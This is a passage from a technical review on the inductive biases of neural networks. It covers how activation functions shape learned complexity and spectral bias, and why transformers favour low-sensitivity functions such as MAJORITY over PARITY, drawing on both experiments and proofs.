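The paper's central claim is that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity $c$, which need not be low. Networks with random weights have complexity $c$ with very high probability. Trained networks have complexity $g(c)$, where $g$ is an unknown monotonic function, so changing the architecture shifts random and trained networks in a similar way. Training succeeds when this level is close to the complexity of the target function $F$. Formally, for two architectures with preferred levels $c_1$ and $c_2$,

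$$|C(F)-g(c_1)|<|C(F)-g(c_2)|\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{the first generalises better}.$$

On this view, ReLU networks do well because people usually train them on simple targets. But since $g$ is unknown, we can't use this view to predict which architecture will suit a given task.

One test used lists of integers from 0 to 15. The label depended on whether their sum, divided by $M$, left a remainder of at most $M/2$. As one integer increases, this label changes twice in every $M$ steps, so a smaller $M$ gives a higher-frequency target. ReLU networks solved the task for $M=10$ but not for $M=7$ or $M=4$, where they fitted the training labels perfectly but failed on new inputs. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, multiplying the input to each unit by a constant could raise the preferred complexity. Some of these networks solved all three versions, and the best constant was larger for higher-frequency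 targets.

Other activations failed even with the best constant, so the strict implication above is too strong. Teney and colleagues also conclude that matching the target's complexity helps but is not enough.

They ran a similar test with a shortcut. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a column of grey pixels, and during training, both the digit and the shade of grey indicated the label. Networks with a small constant relied on the shade. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate constant and then fell, so weakening the bias helped only up to a point.

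The preferred level also doesn't seem to depend on the starting weights. In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained ReLU networks first on high-frequency waves and then on lower-frequency ones. The high frequencies persisted at first but eventually disappeared. This counts against Ramasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that a complex function at the start of training causes a complex one at the end. The architecture may instead cause both.

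### Sequences from random transformers

To test transformers, Teney and colleagues gave random weights to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They started each sequence with one random token (a word or word fragment) and let the model generate 100 more, always taking the most probable. They generated 1,000 sequences for each variant of the model, and these were relatively compressible on average. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. Larger internal values also raised the complexity, and adding layers magnified the differences between activation functions. These design changes affect random transformers much as they affect simpler networks.

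The result is weaker evidence about the function that the transformer computes, because a sensitive function can generate text with a low LZ score. For example, a rule that always outputs the parity of all the bits so far, starting from a single 1, produces another 1 and then zeros forever. This sequence is highly compressible, although the rule is as sensitive as a function can be.

### An activation function without spectral bias

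The activation function also affects the order in which a network learns frequencies. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, replaced ReLU with a triangular "Hat" function:

$$\text{Hat}(p)=\begin{cases}p & 0\le p<1\\ 2-p & 1\le p<2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Their explanation starts from a network with one input and $n$ hidden units, in which the units sit at fixed, evenly spaced points and only the output weights train. As in the kernel account, the error splits into independent patterns, but here the result holds at any width. With the step size they analyse, each training step multiplies the error in pattern $j$ by $1-\lambda_j/\lambda_n$, where $\lambda_n$ is the largest eigenvalue. For ReLU units,

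$$\frac{\lambda_n}{\lambda_j}\sim\frac{n^4}{j^4},$$

and the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues are the ones that oscillate fastest. With 100 units, the smallest eigenvalue is on the order of 100 million times smaller than the largest. For Hat units whose width matches their spacing, the ratio is never more than 6, so the error in every pattern falls below 1% within 26 steps.

The two networks can express the same functions, because a Hat is a sum of three ReLUs:

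$$\text{Hat}(p)=\text{ReLU}(p)-2\,\text{ReLU}(p-1)+\text{ReLU}(p-2).$$

A ReLU unit affects the output everywhere to the right of its kink. Making a narrow bump takes several units whose contributions cancel almost everywhere else, and gradient descent is slow to find such combinations. A Hat unit affects only a short interval, so it can make the bump by itself. Both networks can represent the same functions, so the spectral bias in this model comes from how the weights encode those functions.

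Hong and colleagues then trained all the weights. On the sum of ten sine waves that Rahaman and colleagues had used, a ReLU network had a training error of about $10^{-3}$ after 80,000 passes through the data, while a Hat network reached $10^{-22}$ after 800. The two networks had different learning rates and starting weights, so the activation function may not explain the whole difference. In another experiment, a sine network and a Hat network had the same learning rate and distribution of starting weights, and only the sine network learned the low frequencies first.

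Stopping early probably gives much less protection against high-frequency noise once the spectral bias is removed. When the researchers added a wave of noise to a smooth target, the Hat network's error followed nearly the same course whatever the frequency of the noise.

Researchers disagree on how to rank the common activations. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) says that the kinks in ReLU weaken spectral bias and that tanh and GELU give smoother fits, roughly the reverse of the order in *Neural Redshift*. Part of the difference may come from weight size, since a tanh network with small weights is very smooth. Results for depth also differ. In *From Frequency Bias to Spectral Balance* (2026), deeper ReLU networks learned high frequencies with less delay, although depth made no difference to the complexity of random ReLU networks. These results can both be true because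 learning speed and complexity at random weights are different quantities.

### Learning an activation function for each task

If the bias depends on the activation function, one can search for the activation that best suits a task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) represented an activation function as a chain of straight segments, typically with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the activation fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the activation to reduce the error on held-out examples. They repeated this with new starting weights, then froze the activation and trained new networks with it.

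On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activations gave little or no improvement. A search that started from ReLU ended with a curve very similar to GELU, which researchers had already found by other means.

The results changed when the network had to output the class number as a single value, such as 7 for an image of a seven. With activations learned for each dataset, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.7% on handwritten digits, from 73.9% to 75.1% on clothing, from 42.9% to 54.1% on house numbers and from 16.1% to 22.6% on small photographs. More accurate networks also computed more complex functions. The numbering of clothes or animals is arbitrary, so similar images can require very different outputs. The images and classes were the same as before, so the bias that suits a task depends partly on how the trainer encodes the answers.

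Tabular data often contains columns in which a small change matters a great deal, such as the change from Sunday to Monday in electricity records. On 16 such datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. Among the networks, those with a separate learned activation for each column did best and sometimes surpassed the trees. But the best level of complexity varied by dataset, and on some, simple functions were the most accurate.

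The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition. ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy on new examples, while networks using a single activation function learned from all the tasks together averaged 61.5%. Networks trained on these tasks often show "grokking", meaning they fit their training data early and generalise only much later. Learned activations largely removed the delay, and on one modular addition task the network converged about 10 times faster.

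The activations learned for modular addition resemble sine waves, with a frequency that varies between versions of the task. Besides weakening a bias, these sine-like units let the network express a repeating pattern easily. Modular addition can also be computed by a very short program, so the new activation may have given the network a better-suited simplicity bias as measured by description length, even though its functions look more complex by frequency. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they changed more than complexity. On house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy even at the same complexity.

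They also made collages of a digit and a photograph that both indicated the label. ReLU networks used only the digit and did no better than chance on the photograph alone. An activation function learned for the photographs made networks rely more on them, but with enough training the networks still came to rely mainly on the simpler features. The search for this activation function had also used held-out data in which only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to know the intended rule beforehand.

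Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied the method to transformers and replaced softmax, the function that usually sets the attention weights. Training was two to three times faster on tasks such as adding four-digit numbers. Most of the benefits didn't carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the specialised designs did worse than a standard transformer. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but consistent, and they transferred much better.

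### Bias or ease of training

Interventions like these can show that a component causes a difference. But as in the earlier tanh experiment, ease of training may confound the result, because changing the activation function also changes the gradients. ReLU became popular largely because it keeps gradients from vanishing in deep networks.

The multiplying constant in *Neural Redshift* has this problem. The paper presents it as a way to rescale the weights without side effects on optimisation, but a larger constant also makes each change in the weights have a larger effect. When the 2025 study used tanh units with such a constant, it divided the learning rate by the constant to compensate. The grokking results are ambiguous too, because training stopped after at most 60,000 steps and some of the ReLU networks might have generalised later.

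This objection applies less to some of the evidence. Untrained networks involve no optimisation. On the remainder task, the ReLU networks fitted every training label, so they failed because they learned the wrong function, not because they got stuck during training, though the optimiser may still have influenced which function they learned. The tanh experiment on Boolean functions provided a stronger check by predicting the learned complexity from the prior alone. None of the studies of learned activations includes such a check.

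Chiang and colleagues obtained good predictions with random search, which doesn't use gradients. Teney and colleagues reproduced this result, but not with the network that has no frequency preference, so in that experiment the good predictions depended on the architecture.

Random search does not always match gradient descent, however. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, cite experiments by Peleg and Hein, with at most 32 training examples, in which random search did worse. Pakman and colleagues estimated how many weight settings of a small image network give each combination of training and test accuracy, using 30, 300 and 600 training images. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. The optimizer may therefore matter most when data are scarce, and the architecture may account for more of the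 result when there are more data.

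## Measured sensitivity of transformers

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) by flipping input bits one at a time. This directly measures the function a network computes, which the text generated by a random GPT-2 shows only indirectly.

An LSTM reads a sequence one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory at each step. It can compute PARITY by storing a single bit and flipping it at each 1. A transformer takes in all the tokens together. In each layer, attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feedforward network then processes the result. The number of layers is the same however long the sequence is. Most transformers in these studies are encoders, which read a whole input and return one label. GPT-style decoders instead predict each token from the ones before it.

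### Random weights

The sensitivities below are average sensitivities divided by the input length. On this scale, a Boolean function drawn uniformly at random scores close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.00015 for 20-bit inputs. If random weights produced every function with equal probability, practically every network would score about 0.5. If an architecture regularly scores much lower, its random weights therefore produce a tiny minority of functions far more often than uniform sampling would.

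Bhattamishra and colleagues mostly used strings of 20 bits and drew between 75 and 1,000 networks for each combination of depth, width and other settings. They drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, or from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Either way, most transformers scored very low on sensitivity. The LSTMs scored higher, but still below 0.5.

Networks are not normally initialized with weights that large. The common Xavier scheme uses a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ for a layer of $d$ units, or about 0.06 for 256 units. With Xavier weights, both architectures had low sensitivity and the gap between them narrowed, although the transformers still scored lower. Infinitely wide ReLU networks also have low sensitivity. The correlation formula from De Palma and colleagues implies a bound of 0.14 at 20 bits.

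As with the perceptron, unequal labels may partly explain why sensitivity differs from 0.5. A function that returns 1 on a random tenth of its inputs has a sensitivity of about $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$, even though it has no other regularity. In a sample of 200,000 random networks on 7-bit strings, sensitivity correlated with label balance and with the size of the smallest logical formula, so the sampling results can't fully separate these properties.

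The transformers' sensitivity rose with the number of layers and fell with width and input length. The LSTMs' sensitivity stayed high even at 200 bits. LSTMs still have a bias, since they favour at least one function, PARITY, that has a very short program and the highest possible sensitivity. There are $2^{32}$ functions on 5 bits, so a uniform draw would produce PARITY about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Among 10 million small random LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed it, while none of 10 million random transformers did.

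Kövér and colleagues later sampled random transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 bits, using 500 networks for each of four ways of drawing the weights. They measured the sensitivity at each string, and under all four schemes the values were heavily skewed towards zero. In a uniformly drawn function, a given string has sensitivity 0 with probability $2^{-100}$, so only about one of the $2^{100}$ strings is expected to have it. The study included no LSTMs, so it confirms transformers' bias towards low sensitivity but not the difference between architectures.

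### Training on random labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, starting from Xavier weights, until they made no errors on a training set of 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Across 20 such datasets and 100 runs per architecture, sensitivity rose during training in both. Since average sensitivity is also average frequency, this agrees with the spectral bias of simpler networks.

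Across 100 trained models on each of 15 datasets, the transformers ended at much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. This is stronger evidence than the random-weight comparison, because both architectures started from practical weights and fitted the same labels perfectly. The labels also give almost no direct information about sensitivity, because the chance that 1,000 random 40-bit strings include a pair differing in a single bit is about 1 in 55,000. A network's response to a single flip therefore depends almost entirely on how it extrapolates.

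Low sensitivity in this experiment is not a sign of a useful rule, because the labels are random. A function that returned the 1,000 memorised labels and 0 for all other strings would have a sensitivity of almost zero.

### Sparse functions and wrong labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues used sparse functions to test whether the difference matters when there is a rule to learn. One was the parity of 4 particular bits in a 40-bit string, which has a normalised sensitivity of 0.1. With 30,000 training examples, transformers predicted the parity of new strings well, while LSTMs fitted every training example but did little better than chance on new ones. When the function was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs learned it easily, but transformers struggled even to fit the training data.

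In another experiment, the label was a randomly chosen function of 5 of the 50 input bits, and about 10% of the training labels were wrong. On all ten datasets, transformers predicted clean new examples almost perfectly. LSTMs reached 100% on the training data, including the wrong labels, but scored below 75% on new examples. The transformers' sensitivity matched the target function's, while the LSTMs' ended far above it. On sparse parities with noise, the transformers' training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, which means they had learned the rule without fitting the errors. In some cases, they began to fit the errors too after much longer training.

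In a mixed task, one training set of 15,000 strings of 30 bits combined both kinds of parity. The label was the parity of the whole string if the first bit was 1, and the parity of 4 bits otherwise.

| | Training accuracy | New strings, whole-string parity | New strings, 4-bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | About 75% | 50% | Near 100% |
| LSTM | 100% | Near 100% | 50% |

Trained on the same data, each architecture learned one rule and missed the other. The LSTM memorised the labels of the less sensitive rule but generalised the more sensitive one. An LSTM can track the parity of a whole string with two memory states, but to track the parity of only 4 particular bits it also has to keep track of its position. Whether a network learns the intended rule may therefore depend on which rule is simple for its architecture.

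Bhattamishra and colleagues don't claim that low-sensitivity bias directly explains the transformers' success on sparse functions, and several of their results are reasons for caution. With only 1,000 examples of the 4-bit parity, transformers overfitted in every run. They also failed to generalise well when 5 of 100 bits mattered. When the researchers inserted filler tokens that moved the relevant bits around, both architectures performed about equally well on short inputs and both failed on longer ones. The filler doesn't affect the label, so the task still has low sensitivity in an informal sense. The transformers' earlier advantage may be partly due to the relevant bits always being in the same places.

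Later experiments gave partly similar results. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on FIRST, MAJORITY and PARITY. The networks reached the correct pattern of sensitivities for the first two but not for PARITY. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), Peters, Deng and colleagues randomly flipped bits in the training inputs instead of using wrong labels. Transformers still did better than LSTMs on sparse parities and majorities but typically failed on random sparse functions.

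### From bits to words and image patches

Words and photographs have no bits to flip in this sense. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the measure to them. (A 2024 version had the title *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*.) They divide an input $X$ into $T$ tokens, which are word fragments for text and square patches for images. Then they add random noise to one token at a time and check whether the predicted class changes:

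$$S=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{class}(X)\neq\text{class}(X^{(\tau)})\big]\right],$$

where $X^{(\tau)}$ is the input with noise in token $\tau$. For text, the noise goes into the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. The researchers preferred noise to random replacement because a bit flip leads to a neighbouring input, while a random word or patch may be nothing like the original.

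They measured sensitivity on the training data, since they wanted to know which functions the networks prefer when fitting it.

| Data | Transformers | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.001 and 0.005 | ResNet-18 0.083, ConvMixer 0.083, DenseNet-121 0.367 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.010 | Convolutional 0.045, fully connected 0.051 and 0.056 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet), pretrained models | 0.019 | ConvNeXt 0.034 |
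| Sentence pairs (MRPC) | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| Question pairs (QQP) | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

The noise level varied between datasets, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. On CIFAR-10, all the networks reached similar training accuracy. ConvMixer also cuts images into patches but uses convolutions instead of attention, so its score suggests that patches alone don't cause the low sensitivity of transformers. The convolutional networks differ widely, with DenseNet-121 over four times as sensitive as ResNet-18. On the pretrained ImageNet models, which are the closest in the table to practical systems, the gap between transformers and convolutional networks is less than a factor of two.

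The language results conflict with earlier ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured sensitivity on two review datasets, SST and IMDB, by replacing words at random and by adding noise to embeddings. Sensitivity rose during training there too, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. The two studies used different tasks, and they also measured sensitivity differently. Vasudeva and colleagues rescale every embedding before adding noise, which keeps the relative size of the noise similar across models. No experiment has shown which of these differences explains the conflict.

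Vasudeva and colleagues also separated low sensitivity from sparseness. They trained a single attention layer on artificial sequences in which two rules always gave the right label. One rule used a special token, and the other used a majority vote among many common tokens. When the special token appeared three times and the vote was 3 to 2, changing one token could overturn the vote but could not remove every copy of the special token. The network relied on the special token, and its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers swapped that token for the one belonging to the other label. When the special token appeared once and the vote was 12 to 5, the network relied on the vote instead.

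The network learned the less sensitive rule in both versions, even when a rule that depends on a single token was available. Repeating the evidence for one rule within each example was enough to change which rule the network learned. If the trainer intends the network to learn the rule with less repeated evidence, the same bias leads it to learn a shortcut instead.

### Robustness and flat minima

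Low sensitivity to noise should make a classifier more robust. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images with 14 kinds of artificial corruption, including blur, noise and simulated weather, and the vision transformers were more accurate than the convolutional networks on almost every kind. Because architectures differ in many ways, the researchers also changed sensitivity within one transformer, either by training it on extra noisy images or by adding a penalty when noise in one patch changed the output. Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on corrupted images, particularly those with noise and blur. The ordinary transformers' advantage on simulated weather is more surprising than the benefit of noise training on noisy images.

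The penalty also led to a flatter minimum, where small changes to the weights had less effect on the network's output. Random changes to the weights altered 53% of predictions without the penalty and 40% with it. Many researchers associate flat minima with good generalisation, though the link doesn't always hold. This comparison covers one transformer on one dataset and doesn't show that transformers find flatter minima than other networks. The result fits a theorem by Hahn and Rofin, which implies that transformers computing highly sensitive functions must be in very steep minima.

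### Which input changes count

Most of these networks are small encoders, and many of the tasks have synthetic labels. Vasudeva and colleagues reached similar conclusions with GPT-2, a decoder, on the language tasks. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares GPT-2 with Mamba, a newer architecture that, like an LSTM, carries a memory through the sequence. Mamba's average sensitivity was about 76, compared with 18 for GPT-2. But these figures measure how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the networks' internal values, and Mamba's sensitivity varied widely, with a spread of 54.

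The size of the gap can depend on how the input is changed. Vasudeva and colleagues found that ResNet-18 was about 17 times as sensitive as the vision transformer when they added noise to a single patch, but only about twice as sensitive when they spread weaker noise over the whole image. They prefer single-patch noise because it distinguishes the architectures better. That is reasonable for telling architectures apart, but it means the larger figure comes from a measure favoured for showing a large difference.

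A different way of measuring sensitivity reverses the ranking, making attention layers more sensitive than fully connected ones. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, analysed layers with random weights and let one word's embedding change to any vector of limited size. A fully connected layer's response shrank as the text grew longer, while an attention layer's response stayed large at any length. They consider this an advantage for language, where one word can change the meaning of a passage. Their analysis allows vectors that match no real word, and it measures the change in a layer's output, not in a final label.

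Two measures of sensitivity can differ widely on the same network. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which it had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Accuracy on new sums stayed low until about epoch 9,800, but sensitivity to slight noise in the embeddings had been falling since epoch 3,000. Yet the function the network eventually learned has the highest possible sensitivity to replacing an input, because changing either number to a different one between 0 and 112 always changes the answer.

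## Proofs that transformers favour insensitive functions

Experiments on random and trained transformers showed a bias towards low sensitivity but did not explain it. Transformers with a single layer cannot compute sensitive functions such as PARITY. Deeper ones can, so inability does not explain their bias, but training rarely finds suitable weights for PARITY when the inputs are long.

### What a transformer can represent

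PARITY can be built from operations that transformers learn easily. Hahn and Rofin describe a version that uses two nested majority votes. The first vote marks each one in a string at which more than half of all the ones have appeared, counting from the left and including the current one. The second checks whether more than half of the ones are marked, which is true exactly when the number of ones is odd. With three ones, the second and third are marked, which is two out of three. With four, the third and fourth are marked, which is only half.

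Transformers learn MAJORITY well but struggle with this combination of two votes. Average sensitivity reflects the difference, because each vote contributes a factor of about $\sqrt n$, so two nested votes give about $n$. The program for the nested version is only slightly longer, so program length doesn't reflect how much harder it is to learn. Hahn and Rofin allow that description length may also influence what transformers learn, but they doubt that it can explain the difficulty of PARITY.

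Researchers have also constructed complete transformers for PARITY. Chiang and Cholak built one with two layers in 2022, but their training experiments did not produce such a solution. They noticed that a small change to one weight greatly increased the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga point out in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) that this construction and two later ones rely on unrealistic features. Chiang and Cholak's, for example, needs positional encodings (the numbers that give a transformer each token's position) that depend on the total length of the input.

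Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove these features at the cost of using four layers. Their network has ordinary attention and works at any length with the same weights. In outline, it works like this:

1. The first two layers compute numbers that depend on how many ones the string contains.
2. The third layer uses them to focus attention on the position with that number. If the string has 7 ones, it attends to position 7.
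3. Each position's encoding includes whether its own number is odd or even, so the network copies the answer from there.

(This works directly only when a small share of the bits are ones, so the full network splits the string into several parts and combines their parities.)

The paper doesn't study training, but the construction looks hard to learn. The attention score depends on $1/i$, where $i$ is the position, and near the end of a string of $n$ bits, neighbouring values of $1/i$ differ by only about $1/n^2$, or one ten-thousandth at 100 bits. A slightly larger error in where the attention peaks would make the network read the neighbouring position, which has the opposite parity. The positional encoding also includes $i^{10}$, which reaches $10^{20}$ at position 100.

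Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute PARITY on long inputs, whatever its weights. Such a transformer produces its answer at the last position, where each attention head outputs a ratio of two sums. Every bit contributes separately to these sums, so both are polynomials of degree 1. The rest of the network has a fixed size, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials whose degree does not grow with $n$. Kane proved in 2014 that the sign of such a polynomial has an average sensitivity of at most about $\sqrt n$, up to powers of $\log n$. One layer can compute MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity is close to this limit. PARITY has an average sensitivity of $n$, which is too high for a fixed number of such signs when $n$ is large.

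### One bit among many

For transformers with two or more layers, the explanation has to involve which weights training can find. Hahn and Rofin's argument starts from the fact that attention takes averages. If a head attends equally to $n$ bits coded as $+1$ and $-1$, flipping one bit changes the head's output by $2/n$. The same flip must change PARITY's output by 2, so later parts of the network would have to magnify the change $n$ times.

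A head can also concentrate on a few positions, but with fixed parameters this becomes harder as the input grows. Attention turns each position's score into an attention weight by taking its exponential and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all positions. If the first position scores 5 points above all the others, its exponential is $e^5\approx148$ times as large as each of theirs. It then receives 60% of the attention among 100 positions, 13% among 1,000 and 0.15% among 100,000.

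Earlier results showed that, without layer normalization, changing one bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by $n$. This would explain why PARITY is hard, but it also suggests that FIRST should be hard, which transformers learn easily. Hahn and Rofin therefore consider the influence of all the bits together. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head can depend heavily on the first bit but not on every bit at once. They prove that, for nearly all inputs, the combined influence of the bits on any position's attention weights in the first layer grows no faster than $\log n$, however large that layer's parameters are.

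A few inputs are exceptions. For example, flipping any bit in a string of zeros can change the output of a head that attends to ones, because the head attends to the new 1. Such strings are too rare to affect the average.

### How layer normalization restores sensitivity

Layer normalization can magnify small changes. At each position, it takes the list of values $y$ that represents the token and rescales it:

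$$\text{LayerNorm}(y)=\frac{y-\text{mean}(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(y)+\varepsilon}},$$

where $\sigma^2(y)$ is the variance of the values and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that there are only two values and $\varepsilon=0$. The result is then $(1,-1)$ if the first value is larger and $(-1,1)$ if the second is, even if they differ by a millionth. A tiny change that reverses their order therefore has a large effect.

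Hahn and Rofin define the blowup of a network on an input by taking the largest such magnification in each layer and multiplying these together. (They add 1 to each factor for technical reasons.) They prove that

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Blowup}(x)^2\big]\ge\frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer and $C$ measures the size of the weights. For PARITY, the first term on the right is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000. For MAJORITY it falls from about 0.37 to 0.26. A transformer that computes PARITY on longer and longer inputs thus needs ever larger weights or ever stronger magnification. MAJORITY also needs strong magnification on nearly balanced strings, where a single flip can change the result, but these make up a shrinking share of the inputs.

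### Sensitive transformers are fragile

Magnification is large only when all the values at a position are almost equal. Two values can easily be close by chance, but practical transformers have hundreds or thousands at each position, so a small random change to the weights will almost certainly push some of them apart. The variance then rises, the magnification falls, and the network loses most of its sensitivity.

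Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights $\theta$ move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction:

$$\text{Sharp}_{\rho,n}(T)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

For a transformer $T$ with $L$ layers, $d$ values per position and outputs of $\pm1$, their main theorem gives

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\text{Sharp}_{\rho,n}(T)\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n(T)}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

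The last term is negligible in wide networks. If the outputs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the main term is half as large. The theorem requires $d>12L$, which typical models satisfy. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 4,096 values per position and 32 layers.

For PARITY, the average sensitivity divided by the length is always 1, so the sharpness is close to 1 or higher. A network that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of exactly 1 against labels of $\pm1$, so even a tiny change to the weights can make a perfect PARITY network about as inaccurate as one that ignores its input. For MAJORITY, the ratio is about 0.08 at 101 bits and 0.008 at 10,000, and it approaches 0. The ratio for FIRST is $1/n$, which also approaches 0. A lower bound of 0 allows networks for these functions to be robust, but doesn't prove that they are.

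The theorem fixes the size of the weight change and then lets the inputs grow. However small the change, the transformer fails to compute PARITY once the inputs are long enough. At a fixed length, a small enough change may do no harm, so the theorem does not rule out learning PARITY on short strings.

The proof explains why networks that have learned PARITY on short strings fail on longer ones. Even if some weights compute PARITY at every length, training would have to reach them exactly, because even a tiny deviation causes errors on long enough inputs. The proof also implies that highly sensitive transformers occupy little of the weight space, which is consistent with the low sensitivity of transformers with randomly drawn weights.

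Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorem describes the landscape of possible weights, not the path training takes through it. If training tends to end in flat regions, as some research suggests, it should favour insensitive functions. The theorem also covers only encoders that return a single answer, and it gives no minimum input length for the effect to appear.

### Sharpness in trained networks

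To see whether the effect appears at short lengths, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and the average of the bits, at lengths from 4 to 30. They trained ten networks for each function and length, kept those that had learned the function, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to their weights.

The sharpness of the PARITY networks rose steadily with input length. For the other three functions, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. So the predicted pattern appears well before the inputs become very long. The experiment also shows that transformers can learn PARITY on strings of this length, though the average covers only the successful runs.

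Hahn and Rofin followed 39 successful training runs on 25-bit PARITY. Sharpness jumped when the loss dropped to zero, then declined but stayed above zero. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and as the weights shrank, the magnification from layer normalization grew exponentially. This matches the trade-off in the theory, in which a PARITY network can have smaller weights only if it magnifies more.

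Hahn and Rofin also tested whether the theory explains how transformers fill in missing labels. They drew random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The functions that the transformers extrapolated to all the strings were less sensitive than the originals, especially with few training examples. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, using either the original or the extrapolated functions. Those that learned the extrapolated functions ended up in flatter regions of the loss landscape.

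This supports the link between flatness and what transformers learn but doesn't prove that flatness is the cause. The extrapolated functions were, in effect, shortcuts. Hahn and Rofin caution that a bias towards low sensitivity helps on real tasks only to the extent that they have low sensitivity.

### Strings on which no single flip matters

Kövér and colleagues prove results about a function's whole sensitivity profile, not just its average sensitivity. They ask which functions a transformer with randomly drawn weights can recognise with a fixed margin, meaning that at every input length its output is at least some fixed distance above zero for one label and at least the same distance below zero for the other. The answer depends on the constant $\varepsilon$ in layer normalization.

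Practical networks use $\varepsilon>0$. Each layer can then magnify a change by only a limited amount, so the effect of one bit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and eventually becomes too small to move the output across the margin. With any fixed weights, the transformer therefore fails to recognise any non-constant function once the inputs are long enough. This includes MAJORITY as well as PARITY and FIRST, so the result doesn't explain why some functions are easier to learn than others.

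The bound may also be too loose to be informative for inputs of realistic length. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, a common choice, the limit on magnification is about 317 per layer, or about 100,000 for two layers. The proof multiplies the limits for the original input and the input with one bit flipped, so its bound on the effect of that bit is about $10^{10}/n$ times other constants.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer network recognises PARITY at every length without layer normalization. This does not contradict the result, because the network's positional encodings grow without limit and the proof by Kövér and colleagues applies only to bounded ones. Whether a transformer can compute PARITY on long inputs thus depends on details unrelated to PARITY.

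When $\varepsilon=0$, magnification has no limit, but it is rarely large. For almost every setting of the weights, the transformer has at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity 0 once $n$ is large enough. With 64 values per position and two layers, this is $n^{10.75}$, whereas a uniformly drawn function has about a 37% chance of having none. Experiments with random transformers suggest that the true number grows exponentially, but nobody has proved this.

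The weights that compute functions with fewer strings of sensitivity 0 than the theorem requires have measure zero, so randomly drawn weights have probability 0 of computing such a function at all lengths. PARITY and FIRST have no strings of sensitivity 0, and neither does the parity of any fixed set of bits. For MAJORITY on 100 bits, about 84% of strings have sensitivity 0. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute MAJORITY occupy a positive volume, but the theorem doesn't show this.

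The proof covers weights drawn either uniformly from a bounded region or from a very narrow bell curve. For a network with a million weights, the bell curve's standard deviation would be about 0.0002, far smaller than in ordinary initialisation. Kövér and colleagues believe the result also holds for the usual Xavier scheme.

### Why transformers learn FIRST anyway

Kövér and colleagues call functions that have no strings of sensitivity 0 "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs. But their transformers learned FIRST and MAJORITY perfectly on 100-bit strings, though not PARITY.

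The theorem groups FIRST with PARITY, while the experiments group it with MAJORITY. At 100 bits, average sensitivity predicts the results better, because it is far higher for PARITY than for the other two. Hahn and Rofin's bound also separates PARITY from FIRST and MAJORITY.

Kövér and colleagues explain that their theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, which may be longer than any used in practice. For example, an attention head that gives the first bit 60% of its attention among 100 positions can easily compute FIRST, but with the same weights that share approaches zero as the string grows. Making attention scores increase with $\log n$ solves this problem, as Hahn and Rofin point out. If the first position's advantage is $\ln n$ points, it keeps about half of the attention at any length. The theorem excludes such scores because it fixes the weights before the length increases.

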